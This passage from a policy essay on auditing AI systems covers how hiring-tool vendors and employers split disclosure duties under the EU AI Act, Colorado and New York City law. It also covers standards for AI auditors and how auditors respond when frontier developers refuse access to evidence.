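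An auditor who examined only the vendor might see those tests but wouldn't know that any customer used a cutoff of 80. An auditor who examined only the employer would find that it applied the same cutoff to everyone. If the employer had recorded applicants' sex, this auditor could calculate the 0.6 but couldn't explain it. The explanation matters because a US employer can defend such a gap by showing that its selection method is job-related.

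To find and explain the gap, the auditor needs evidence from both companies, and each company needs some of the other's.

| | Should give the auditor | Should give the other company |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Model version, training data, and bias tests at a range of cutoffs | Known weaknesses, the settings it has tested, and notice of updates |
| Employer | Applicants' scores and demographic data, settings, and interview and hiring decisions | The settings it uses, complaints, and unexpected results |

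### The EU AI Act

From December 2, 2027, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will cover hiring tools. They divide duties between the employer and the vendor, which the Act calls the provider. A separate rule covers any general-purpose model inside the tool.

- Under Article 13, the vendor must supply instructions that cover the tool's accuracy, its known risks and how to interpret its output. When appropriate, they must also cover its performance for specific groups and its training and test data.
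- Under Article 25, the vendor and any company that supplies a component must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply.
- Under Article 26, the employer must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must tell the vendor and the authorities about serious incidents and about certain risks, including risks to fundamental rights.
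- Under Article 53, which already applies, the developer of a general-purpose model must document its capabilities and limitations for companies that build it into their own systems.

These rules could reveal the problem with career gaps, but they don't guarantee it. A vendor could decide that it is appropriate to report only results by sex at the median. The employer doesn't have to tell the vendor its cutoff unless the employer already suspects a problem. If the tool uses another company's language model, the documentation under Article 53 goes to the vendor, and the employer learns of any warning in it only if the vendor passes the warning on.

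The six-month minimum for keeping logs can also be too short for an annual audit, since an employer could delete January's logs before an auditor arrived in December. Other laws may require the employer to keep hiring records for longer. The Act doesn't require an outside audit of most hiring tools, so the information will mainly pass between the two companies and to the authorities.

### Colorado's law

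Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the old one's requirements for reasonable care and annual impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

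The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a developer must give each deployer:

- the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses;
- the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them;
- known limitations and risks;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
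- the information that the deployer needs for its notices to consumers.

The developer must also tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time. Both companies must keep records for at least three years, which would suit an annual audit much better than a six-month minimum.

The vendor in the example would have to disclose the problem with career gaps as a known limitation. But the law doesn't expressly require it to test for such problems, so a vendor that never tested would have nothing to disclose. The employer doesn't have to give the vendor any information, and neither company has to use an auditor. If the tool contributes to a rejection, the employer must explain the tool's role to the applicant within 30 days and offer a way to request details. The employer has to provide only the details the vendor has supplied, so the applicant may not learn what the vendor left out.

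### Audit clauses in supply contracts

An employer can often get more from its vendor by contract than the AI laws require. Two older EU laws require audit rights in some contracts. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for another must allow audits by its customer or an auditor the customer appoints. This duty would normally cover a vendor that scores an employer's applicants, but the audit concerns data protection, not bias. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires their contracts for critical technology services to include rights of access, inspection and audit.

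A good contract clause for a hiring tool would let the employer's auditor see the vendor's bias tests, question the vendor's engineers and export the scores of rejected applicants. It would name the auditor as a permitted recipient under any confidentiality agreement. It would also remain in force after the contract ends, because an employer that switches vendors still needs evidence about the tool it used before.

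Large employers can probably negotiate such terms, but a company with 60 staff will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Article 25 of the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office publish voluntary model terms for suppliers, which could help. Colorado voids most clauses that would make one company cover the other's liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination. A vendor that can't pass this liability to its customers has a stronger reason to find out how they use its tool.

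### Missing audits and notices in New York City

The best evidence on how the split between developer and deployer works in practice comes from New York City's Local Law 144. The law makes the employer alone responsible for arranging a yearly bias audit, publishing a summary of it, and notifying applicants. The vendor may commission an audit but is not responsible for it, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law doesn't set a pass mark or require an employer to stop using a tool with bad results.

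In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. The 267 of them that were hiring in the city at the time had only 14 reports and 12 notices between them.

These numbers look terrible, but they don't establish how many employers broke the law. An employer with no visible documents might have:

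- used no automated tool;
- used one that it had decided the law didn't cover;
- sent its notice by email or post, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply;
- posted its documents somewhere hard to find;
- been unaware of the law, or still looking for an auditor;
- commissioned an audit and chosen not to publish it.

Only some of these would be breaches, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." They could count the employers that visibly complied, but they couldn't calculate a compliance rate because nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law covered.

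Selective publication probably also affects the published results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing a bad ratio can help someone sue the employer, while withholding it carries little risk if the city can't tell whether the law applied.

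### How employers decide whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and have different duties. An employer that gives the tool's score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 40% needs an audit, but one that reverses the weights doesn't.

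The employer in the example rejects everyone below 80, so the law should cover its tool. But the employer could ask recruiters to glance at each rejected CV and then describe the score as one factor among several. To show that this description was false, someone would need records of how often recruiters disagreed with the score, which only the employer has. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some of them may well have been right.

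Companies commonly decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, and a regulator could hardly classify every hiring process in New York. But an employer can make this decision without telling anyone. A city could require employers to file a short statement naming each automated hiring tool they use and explaining why any of them is exempt. This would create some paperwork for employers with simple tools, but it would put their decisions on record as management assertions, and inspectors could test a sample of them.

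Colorado's test is harder to avoid, because a tool counts if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A score with 40% of the weight would normally qualify. Employers will still decide first whether a tool counts, but the attorney general may adopt rules with presumptions and examples.

### Missing data and reluctant vendors

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts on Local Law 144 in the second half of 2023. Vendors were often reluctant to release data about their tools, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers sometimes kept data from the auditor. One interviewee described the vendor as the only adversarial party in an audit and said the auditors had to be fairly aggressive to get what they needed. The vendor had no duty to open its records, answer questions or volunteer anything, even though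 the employer was legally required to get an audit.

Some employers had never recorded applicants' race or sex and believed that their tools therefore couldn't be biased. One client without data on sex assumed an even split because the US population is roughly half male. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules forbid this. The rules leave the choice of data so open that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that produce excellent results. The sample was small and not every active auditor agreed to take part, so the interviews can't show how common these practices were.

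A later study suggests that most of the published audits have missing data. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. Of these, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants.

Even a modest amount of missing data can change the conclusion. Suppose the tool selects 54 of the 600 women and 60 of the 600 men who gave their sex. The selection rates are 9% and 10%, so the ratio is 0.9. Another 100 applicants left the question blank. To find a lower bound for the women's ratio, Gerchick and colleagues would assume that all 100 are women whom the tool rejected. The women's rate then falls to 54/700, or 7.7%, and the ratio falls to 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

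When they assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to a single group, which they acknowledge is unlikely, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Neither figure shows that the tools discriminated, but a reader who sees only a published ratio of 0.9 can't know how much the missing applicants could change it. Auditors could publish the range of possible ratios without collecting new data.

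### Pooled audits

An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several employers if that employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. Pooling helps small employers, who may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation, and it can reveal faults in the model that show up only in a large sample. But it can also hide how one employer uses the tool.

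Suppose ten employers use the same hiring tool, and each has 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants. At nine of them, the tool selects 20% of both groups. The tenth uses a different setting, and the tool selects 10% of its women and 20% of its men. Across all ten, the tool selects 1,900 of 10,000 women and 2,000 of 10,000 men, a ratio of 0.95. The tenth employer can post this combined ratio on its website, although its own ratio is 0.5.

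Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. They also found different employers posting many identical results. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that were probably based partly on the same calculations. Sharing calculations may be lawful, but readers can learn little from the resulting audits about any one of these companies.

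The law's measure for scoring tools has a similar weakness because it compares how often each group scores above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. The employer in the example could therefore publish its ratio of 0.96 and comply fully. An auditor with the vendor's pooled data and the employer's settings could report both the general result and the result at the employer's cutoff, and a better law would require both.

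Some employers had too little data of their own and used test data instead. The city sets no standards for test data, and at least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, which provide no information about how the tool treats real people.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His office called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The breaches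 were not proven, for the reasons that Wright and colleagues give.

The Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, said the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, and applicants who don't know a tool scored them have no reason to complain.

The city promised improvements (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study and public report on how such tools affect employees. The study may produce useful evidence, but it doesn't give auditors access to vendors.

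### Placing the duty on the cheapest supplier

One way to divide the duties is to make whoever can supply each piece of information most cheaply responsible for it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a similar argument in 1970, that the costs of accidents should generally fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. Suppose a thorough bias test of the hiring tool costs $50,000 and the vendor has 500 customers. If the vendor runs the test once and shares the results, the cost is $100 per customer. If every customer runs its own test, the total is $25 million, and most of them will do a worse job. But the employer can report its cutoff in a minute.

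Small employers have little power to negotiate this division by contract, and the job applicants who would benefit most from it aren't parties to the contract. The law should therefore require the company that can easily supply each item to do so, and stop that company from contracting out of the duty.

If the vendor hosts the tool on its own servers, however, it may already have every customer's settings and scores, and could supply them more easily than the employer. Confidentiality agreements can seem an obstacle to disclosure, but the law can override them for auditors. The party that can supply information most easily may also have the most reason to hide it. For example, the vendor can easily produce its career-gap tests, but it might lose hundreds of customers by disclosing them. An auditor should therefore be able to check the vendor's results against the employer's data.

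Responsibility for the hiring decision also shouldn't depend on who can supply information most easily. The employer chose the tool and the cutoff, so it should remain responsible for having an audit. Groves and colleagues recommend that future laws consider audit duties for vendors as well. New York City put the whole audit duty on employers mainly because it has little authority over vendors elsewhere. But a city could forbid employers to use a tool unless its vendor had agreed to give auditors specified information. Vendors that wanted customers in New York would then have to agree, wherever they were based.

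### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an employer could build a CV screener from one without the developer ever knowing. The developer then can't notify the employer of a newly discovered problem or answer questions from the employer's auditor on a reliable schedule.

The developer can still publish what it knows once, for everyone, with little extra work. This could include the model's test results, known weaknesses and a description of its training data, with later corrections on the same page. The employer would supply the rest. The auditor can also download the same model and examine it without anyone's permission, though there are things it can't reconstruct, mainly the training history.

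The AI Act only partly follows this division. Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from documenting them for other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. These developers must still publish a summary of the training content. An employer that turns such a model into a CV screener generally becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must test and document it. Article 25 requires written agreements with suppliers and exempts most open-source components, but not general-purpose models. A developer can hardly negotiate an agreement with a company it doesn't know, though a standard licence with documentation attached might be enough.

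In Colorado, a developer must provide documentation only for uses that it marketed, configured or otherwise intended. So the developer of a general open-weight model would probably not have to give the employer any. That is reasonable for information about hiring, which the developer doesn't have, but less reasonable for general test results that it could quickly publish.

### When the deployer fine-tunes the model

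Suppose the employer fine-tunes the vendor's tool on ten years of its own hiring decisions. If its managers used to favour men, the tool may learn to do so as well. The vendor's test results now describe a different model from the one in use, and the employer can most easily provide information about the new training data and its effects. The vendor should still supply its original results, because the auditor needs them to tell whether the bias existed before the fine-tuning.

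The AI Act handles this fairly well. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the vendor must cooperate and share the necessary information. But a change counts as substantial only if the vendor didn't plan for it in its original assessment of the system. A vendor that sells fine-tuning as a standard feature may have planned for it. If so, the vendor remains the provider even though it has never seen the tool's latest training data. The vendor's contract should require the deployer to test the tool after each round of fine-tuning and send back the results.

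Colorado's law leaves a larger gap. It treats some companies that modify a tool as developers, but not those that develop a tool only for internal use. An employer that fine-tunes a tool for its own hiring therefore seems to remain only a deployer. It must keep records and notify applicants, but nobody has to document what the fine-tuning changed. An auditor should ask for the tool as it was before fine-tuning and run the same CVs through both versions.

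## Standards for the auditor: independence, methods and refused access

An AI audit needs standards for the company that define what counts as passing, and standards for the auditor that define who may do the work, how much evidence is enough and what happens if the company refuses to provide it. Lawmakers have written much more about companies than about auditors. In May 2026 John Curran, the Republican leader of the Illinois Senate, complained that nothing in the state's audit bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being the auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then clarified who may conduct an audit. The Act requires "demonstrated competence," including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. TechNet, a trade association, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations."

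### Criteria that the company wrote

The developer cannot change some of the duties that an Illinois auditor checks. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a large frontier developer must publish a framework, review it every year and issue a transparency report with each new model. An auditor can check whether the developer did these things on time. But the developer must also comply with its framework, and because it writes the framework itself, it has some control over what this duty requires.

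Suppose two developers each release a new model without extra safeguards, knowing that it completed 58% of the biology tasks in the running example. In its framework, the first developer promises safeguards for any model that completes at least half of the tasks. The second promises to "consider relevant evaluations and apply mitigations as appropriate." The first developer has broken its promise, and its auditor must report a material deviation. Although the two models are equally dangerous, the second developer's auditor may have nothing to report, because that developer considered the result and decided that no mitigation was appropriate.

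Before starting work, an auditor can ask what evidence would show that the developer had broken each promise. If no evidence could show this, the report should list the promise as untestable instead of counting it as kept.

The Illinois Act lets a developer modify its framework, including any precise commitments in it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that expected a model to cross its threshold in May could raise the threshold in April and comply with both versions. The auditor can't prevent this, but it can report the change next to any test result that would have crossed the old threshold.

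The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) uses vague terms, and the auditors assessing compliance let platforms define them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the accounting firm EY used the text of the law as its criteria for Facebook and added "management's definition" of some terms. For example, Facebook took "without undue delay" to mean 72 hours when handling complaints, and counted users as "frequently" posting illegal content from their seventh infringement in a year. Holznagel found no case in which EY called a definition inadequate, and EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* notes that platforms interpreted terms differently, which led to significant variation in some benchmarks.

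The published results suggest that vague duties are easier to pass. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the auditors' conclusions on each duty across 23 services. (KPMG audits some of these platforms itself.)

| Duty under the DSA | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
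| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks by reasonable and effective measures | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were almost five times as likely to fail a platform on notifying people as on reducing risks. The difference may reflect how they audited risk. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks, which a platform can do well while still misjudging the risk. Platforms may also simply be worse at sending notices.

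### Professional standards on offer

Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of a set of rules for auditing financial statements, which don't cover dangerous capabilities. The Act doesn't define the phrase, so auditors will have to work out which standards fit.

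The most useful general standard is probably International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000, which covers assurance on subjects other than past financial information, such as a company's carbon emissions. It requires an independent practitioner to gather sufficient evidence, document it and state a conclusion with limited or reasonable assurance. American accountants follow similar rules, called attestation standards.

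ISAE 3000 also requires the practitioner to determine, before accepting the work, that the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable criteria let different practitioners judge the same facts reasonably consistently. A developer's promise to act "as appropriate" would be unlikely to meet that test, so an auditor following ISAE 3000 would have a professional reason to ask for something more precise. However, the standard has no guidance on testing a model, so the auditor would need to bring in specialists who know how to get a model to show its full abilities.

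ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is more specific to AI but covers a narrower kind of audit. It sets requirements for organizations that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. These certifiers must be impartial, use auditors who understand AI and allow enough time for the work. Meeting the standard doesn't qualify them to judge whether a developer's biology tests were sound.

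The DSA comes closest to what a frontier audit needs, because its auditors check whether a technology company has complied with a law. Under Article 37, auditors must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, and must not sell it any in the 12 months after. They also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. Delegated Regulation 2024/436 requires reasonable assurance and a separate conclusion on each obligation. Auditors must also test algorithmic systems if they have reasonable doubts about compliance.

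Auditors have been cautious about assessing algorithms. EY's report on YouTube gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems," and Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. In a frontier audit, the same disclaimer would exclude the model itself. FTI Consulting, the first auditor of the social network X, was somewhat bolder. It ran readability tests to judge whether X's terms were in plain language, and published the benchmark it had used.

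An auditor of frontier AI could follow both ISAE 3000's reporting rules and the DSA's limits on selling other services to the company being audited. But it would still lack an agreed method for testing dangerous capabilities, which none of these standards provides.

### What California has enacted

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors directly. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of auditors by January 1, 2029. Auditors must disclose which standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They don't have to pass an exam, and the register must include a statement that California doesn't endorse anyone listed.

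Registered auditors must follow these independence rules:

- They may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though a reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as one.
- They may not audit their own work, such as a control that they designed for the company.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while working on the audit.
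- Firms may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the past 12 months.

Earlier versions barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version lets them apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes to do that has a reason to please the company, and the temptation will often be strong because AI companies compete for people who can evaluate frontier models.

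AB 1405 handles missing evidence better than the Illinois Act does. Every report must describe any material gaps in what the auditor could see or use, and anything in scope that it didn't assess. The auditor must keep the documentation behind its results for at least ten years. But it only has to give the report to the company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards. This avoids duplication, and those standards are strict about financial ties. Following them doesn't make an accountant competent to judge a test of an AI model's biological knowledge, but they require accountants to bring in outside experts where they lack expertise.

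The penalties are fairly mild. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer it to the attorney general. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

SB 813 adds an optional higher status for auditors, though no company has to hire an auditor that holds it. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the same agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations," which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The organizations may accept market-rate fees from those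 companies, but not fees that depend on the result. Once designated, they must report each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding.

AB 1405 probably doesn't apply to the Illinois audit, even for a developer based in San Francisco. The bill covers audits of the controls needed to comply with "state law," and registered auditors must list the California laws they work under. In any case, the first Illinois audits will begin a year before California's register must open.

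### The objection that California acted too early

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and EY, argued in August that California should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what an audit should examine. It pointed out that SB 813 doesn't require a designated organization to have minimum experience, accreditation from a recognized body or independently validated methods. A state designation could still impress customers and courts. The alliance would have California require companies to do their own impact assessments of high-risk AI instead of outside audits.

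The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar case against AB 1405. Its representative called the bill "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to questionable audits and distrust, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). In a joint letter, the Chamber and three technology trade associations called the auditing field "virtually non-existent."

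Supporters see the same gap as the reason to act. The Transparency Coalition's chief executive compared AI audits to audited financial statements and called AB 1405 a good first step. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several earlier bills, including SB 53, that lost their audit requirements before they passed. It treats the trade associations' letter as evidence that the main obstacle to such requirements was the lack of rules on who may audit and how. Audit requirements could be delayed for a very long time if California waited for a mature profession before regulating auditors, and for regulated auditors before requiring audits.

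In financial auditing, the legal requirement came before the standards, which is the order the opponents dislike. In 1933, Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public, and the American profession adopted its generally accepted auditing standards only in the late 1940s. The early audits were often poor, but they gave the profession a reason to agree on standards and mistakes to learn from.

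Opponents of SB 813 improved the bill. It originally created a seven-member commission to write safety standards for the whole AI industry, and the Chamber reasonably objected that seven people couldn't know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field. In August the legislature removed the commission, along with the bill's two tiers of standards, which Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, had praised.

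The objection about timing is still fairly strong against SB 813's designations, because the agency will have to tell good methods from bad before experts agree on which are good. It is weaker against AB 1405's register, which mainly makes auditors disclose what they do. Comparing those disclosures is one way to find out which methods deserve to become standards. Letting companies assess themselves is cheaper than either, but then nobody outside the company would look for the missing 58% result.

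### The Gujarat trial

None of these standards changes who chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on whether that matters comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Gujarat required many factories to have a private firm audit their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, much as a developer will in Illinois.

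The trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent a second team to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

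The usual system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems during the trial reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives were at fault, not just a few dishonest firms.

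The factories' emissions then fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with factories under the usual system, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. The drop was modest, but notable for a reform that changed only the rules for auditors. It probably depended on a regulator that could punish the worst polluters once it had accurate readings.

The researchers made all the changes at once, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The repeated measurements may have mattered as much as the random assignment or the central fund. A government that copied only the central fund shouldn't expect the full effect.

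### A market with few developers and few auditors

Random assignment works best in a large market. Suppose six developers need an audit each year and only three firms are qualified. A developer would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the same firm again the next year, and each firm would expect to audit every developer again soon. Staff would also move between the firms and the developers. A developer couldn't replace the firm it was assigned, but the firm might still soften its report to protect other work, such as paid evaluations, or its early access to new models.

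A lottery could also pick an auditor with a conflict of interest. If two of the three firms had recently done other work for a developer, excluding them would leave only one. Having a public body assign auditors after checking for conflicts seems more practical. California's proposed ASSURE Act, under which the state would assign evaluators, comes closer to this than the Illinois Act does.

Central payment should transfer to AI more easily, because it doesn't need a large market. A state could charge each developer a fee and pay the auditors itself. A fee covering a $5 million audit would be at most 1% of yearly revenue for any company that the Illinois audit duty covers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic similarly proposed government or pooled funding in June 2026, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer for money.

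Repeating measurements, as the Gujarat team did, would only partly work for AI audits. A second team could rerun a sample of the capability tests, or check that a release decision came after the test report. But no instrument can measure whether a safety officer has real power, as one can measure what comes out of a chimney, so two competent auditors could read the same minutes and disagree. A second team would also need access to the developer's secrets, which developers would resist.

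The Gujarat auditors could take their own readings at a factory, but an auditor of a frontier AI developer depends on the developer for most of its evidence. Even an honest, well-paid and randomly chosen auditor could therefore miss the contractor's log. Better incentives would give that auditor more reason to look for the log and to complain if the developer refused to hand it over.

### What an auditor can do when the company refuses

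Suppose the auditor finds the contractor's invoice and asks for the test log, but the developer refuses, citing trade secrets. The auditor should first make the request in writing, explain why the log is reasonably necessary and offer to read it on the developer's premises. If the developer still refuses, the auditor can take the matter to the board. If the board supports the refusal, the auditor has to decide what to put in its report.

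An auditor that is refused access should at least state the scope limitation by describing what it asked for, why that access mattered and what reason the developer gave. Whether the limitation also changes the conclusion depends on how much of the audit it affects. ISAE 3000 and the standards for financial audits use broadly the same four types of conclusion.

| Situation | Conclusion | In the example |
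|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence and no material deviation | Unqualified | The developer substantially complied. |
| A material but confined gap or deviation | Qualified | It substantially complied, except that the auditor could not examine the contractor's tests. |
| Material deviations that affect the whole subject | Adverse | It did not substantially comply. |
| Gaps too wide for any overall judgment | Disclaimer | The auditor expresses no conclusion. |

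One missing log would probably justify a qualified conclusion. If the developer withheld all of its research team's records, the auditor should decline to conclude, because it couldn't tell how many other results it was missing. Many readers will take a qualified conclusion as a pass, so the auditor's report should state the exception in its first paragraph. In Illinois the developer also publishes a high-level summary of the findings, but the Act doesn't expressly require that summary to include the exception.

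A disclaimer puts more pressure on the developer. The Illinois Act requires the auditor's report to describe whether the developer has substantially complied, so a report that declines to do so arguably doesn't meet the Act's requirement. That prospect would give the developer a strong reason to find the log, but also a reason to look for a less demanding auditor.

The auditor can resign, but that may help the company if nobody learns why. A company listed in the United States must report its auditor's departure within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements, and the departing auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account. Neither the Illinois Act nor AB 1405 has such a rule, so a frontier developer could lose one auditor over the log and hire another that doesn't know about it. Illinois could close this gap with a simple requirement that the developer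 and the departing auditor both explain any change of auditor to the Attorney General.

The auditor could also tell a regulator directly. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, if an auditor of a listed company's accounts finds a likely illegal act that materially affects those accounts, and management fails to deal with it, the auditor must tell the board. If the board then fails to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission, the auditor must do so. The Illinois Act gives AI auditors no such duty. It lets developers impose confidentiality requirements and makes no express exception for reports to the state. An auditor should insist on that exception when it negotiates its contract.

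### Negative and withheld conclusions in the DSA audits

Audits under the DSA have produced the largest published set of such conclusions for technology companies. These are the overall conclusions from the first two rounds, based on KPMG's figures.

| Overall conclusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 23 |

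This table makes the audits look harsher than they were, because failing one obligation out of dozens is normally enough for a negative overall conclusion. The share of individual obligations with a negative conclusion fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025. Those percentages exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, including some of the most contested ones. Two more services, the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published their reports by December 2025.

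Auditors withheld conclusions for two main reasons. Zalando's auditor cited insufficient evidence, which is an ordinary scope limitation. For Facebook and Instagram, the main reason was that the European Commission was already investigating them. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the central duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It argued that the Commission might have significant evidence to the contrary. EY said Facebook had "cooperated fully," so refused access was not the reason.

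An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had recommended this approach. Albert suggests that the firms were also worried about their own liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it, which seems right. In any audit, someone else may have evidence that the auditor lacks. The auditor can still state a conclusion based on the evidence it has seen and mention the investigation. If auditors skip the duties under investigation, their audits will be least useful in the areas where a problem is most likely.

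FTI did reach conclusions on the duties for which the Commission was investigating X, and several were negative. In one case, X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks related to its use of data, but never produced it. FTI counted gaps in X's risk assessments as failures to comply. When a law requires a company to do an assessment, a company that can't show one has probably broken the law, so the auditor can treat the missing document as more than a limit on its own work. FTI reached no conclusion on a separate duty to preserve supporting documents because it couldn't verify that X had kept them.

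X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and replaced FTI with BDO for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Companies can have good reasons to change auditors, and some EU rules for other audits require it. But of the 19 services in the first round, only X and the marketplace AliExpress changed auditors for the second, and X was the only one whose auditor had given negative conclusions on systemic risk.

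Some companies keep a critical auditor. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI has found for two years in a row that Pornhub does not comply with its duty to protect minors, rejecting the site's argument that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites.

These practices will soon affect a frontier developer directly. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules. ChatGPT will then need a yearly independent audit, which will cover risks such as illegal content and harm to minors instead of biological weapons. But the auditor will face the same choice between examining the model and disclaiming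 any opinion on it.

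## Who is responsible when disclosure fails

An audit can miss something important because the company hid it, because nobody who dealt with the auditor knew about it, or because the auditor never asked. The audit report misleads readers equally in each case, but the same party isn't always to blame. Most AI laws so far put the whole penalty on the company, and most of the penalties are small.

### Six ways to miss the same log

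Suppose the auditor in the running example signs a favourable report, and the contractor's 58% result comes out a year later. The log could have been missing from the audit for any of six reasons.

| Failure | What happened | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
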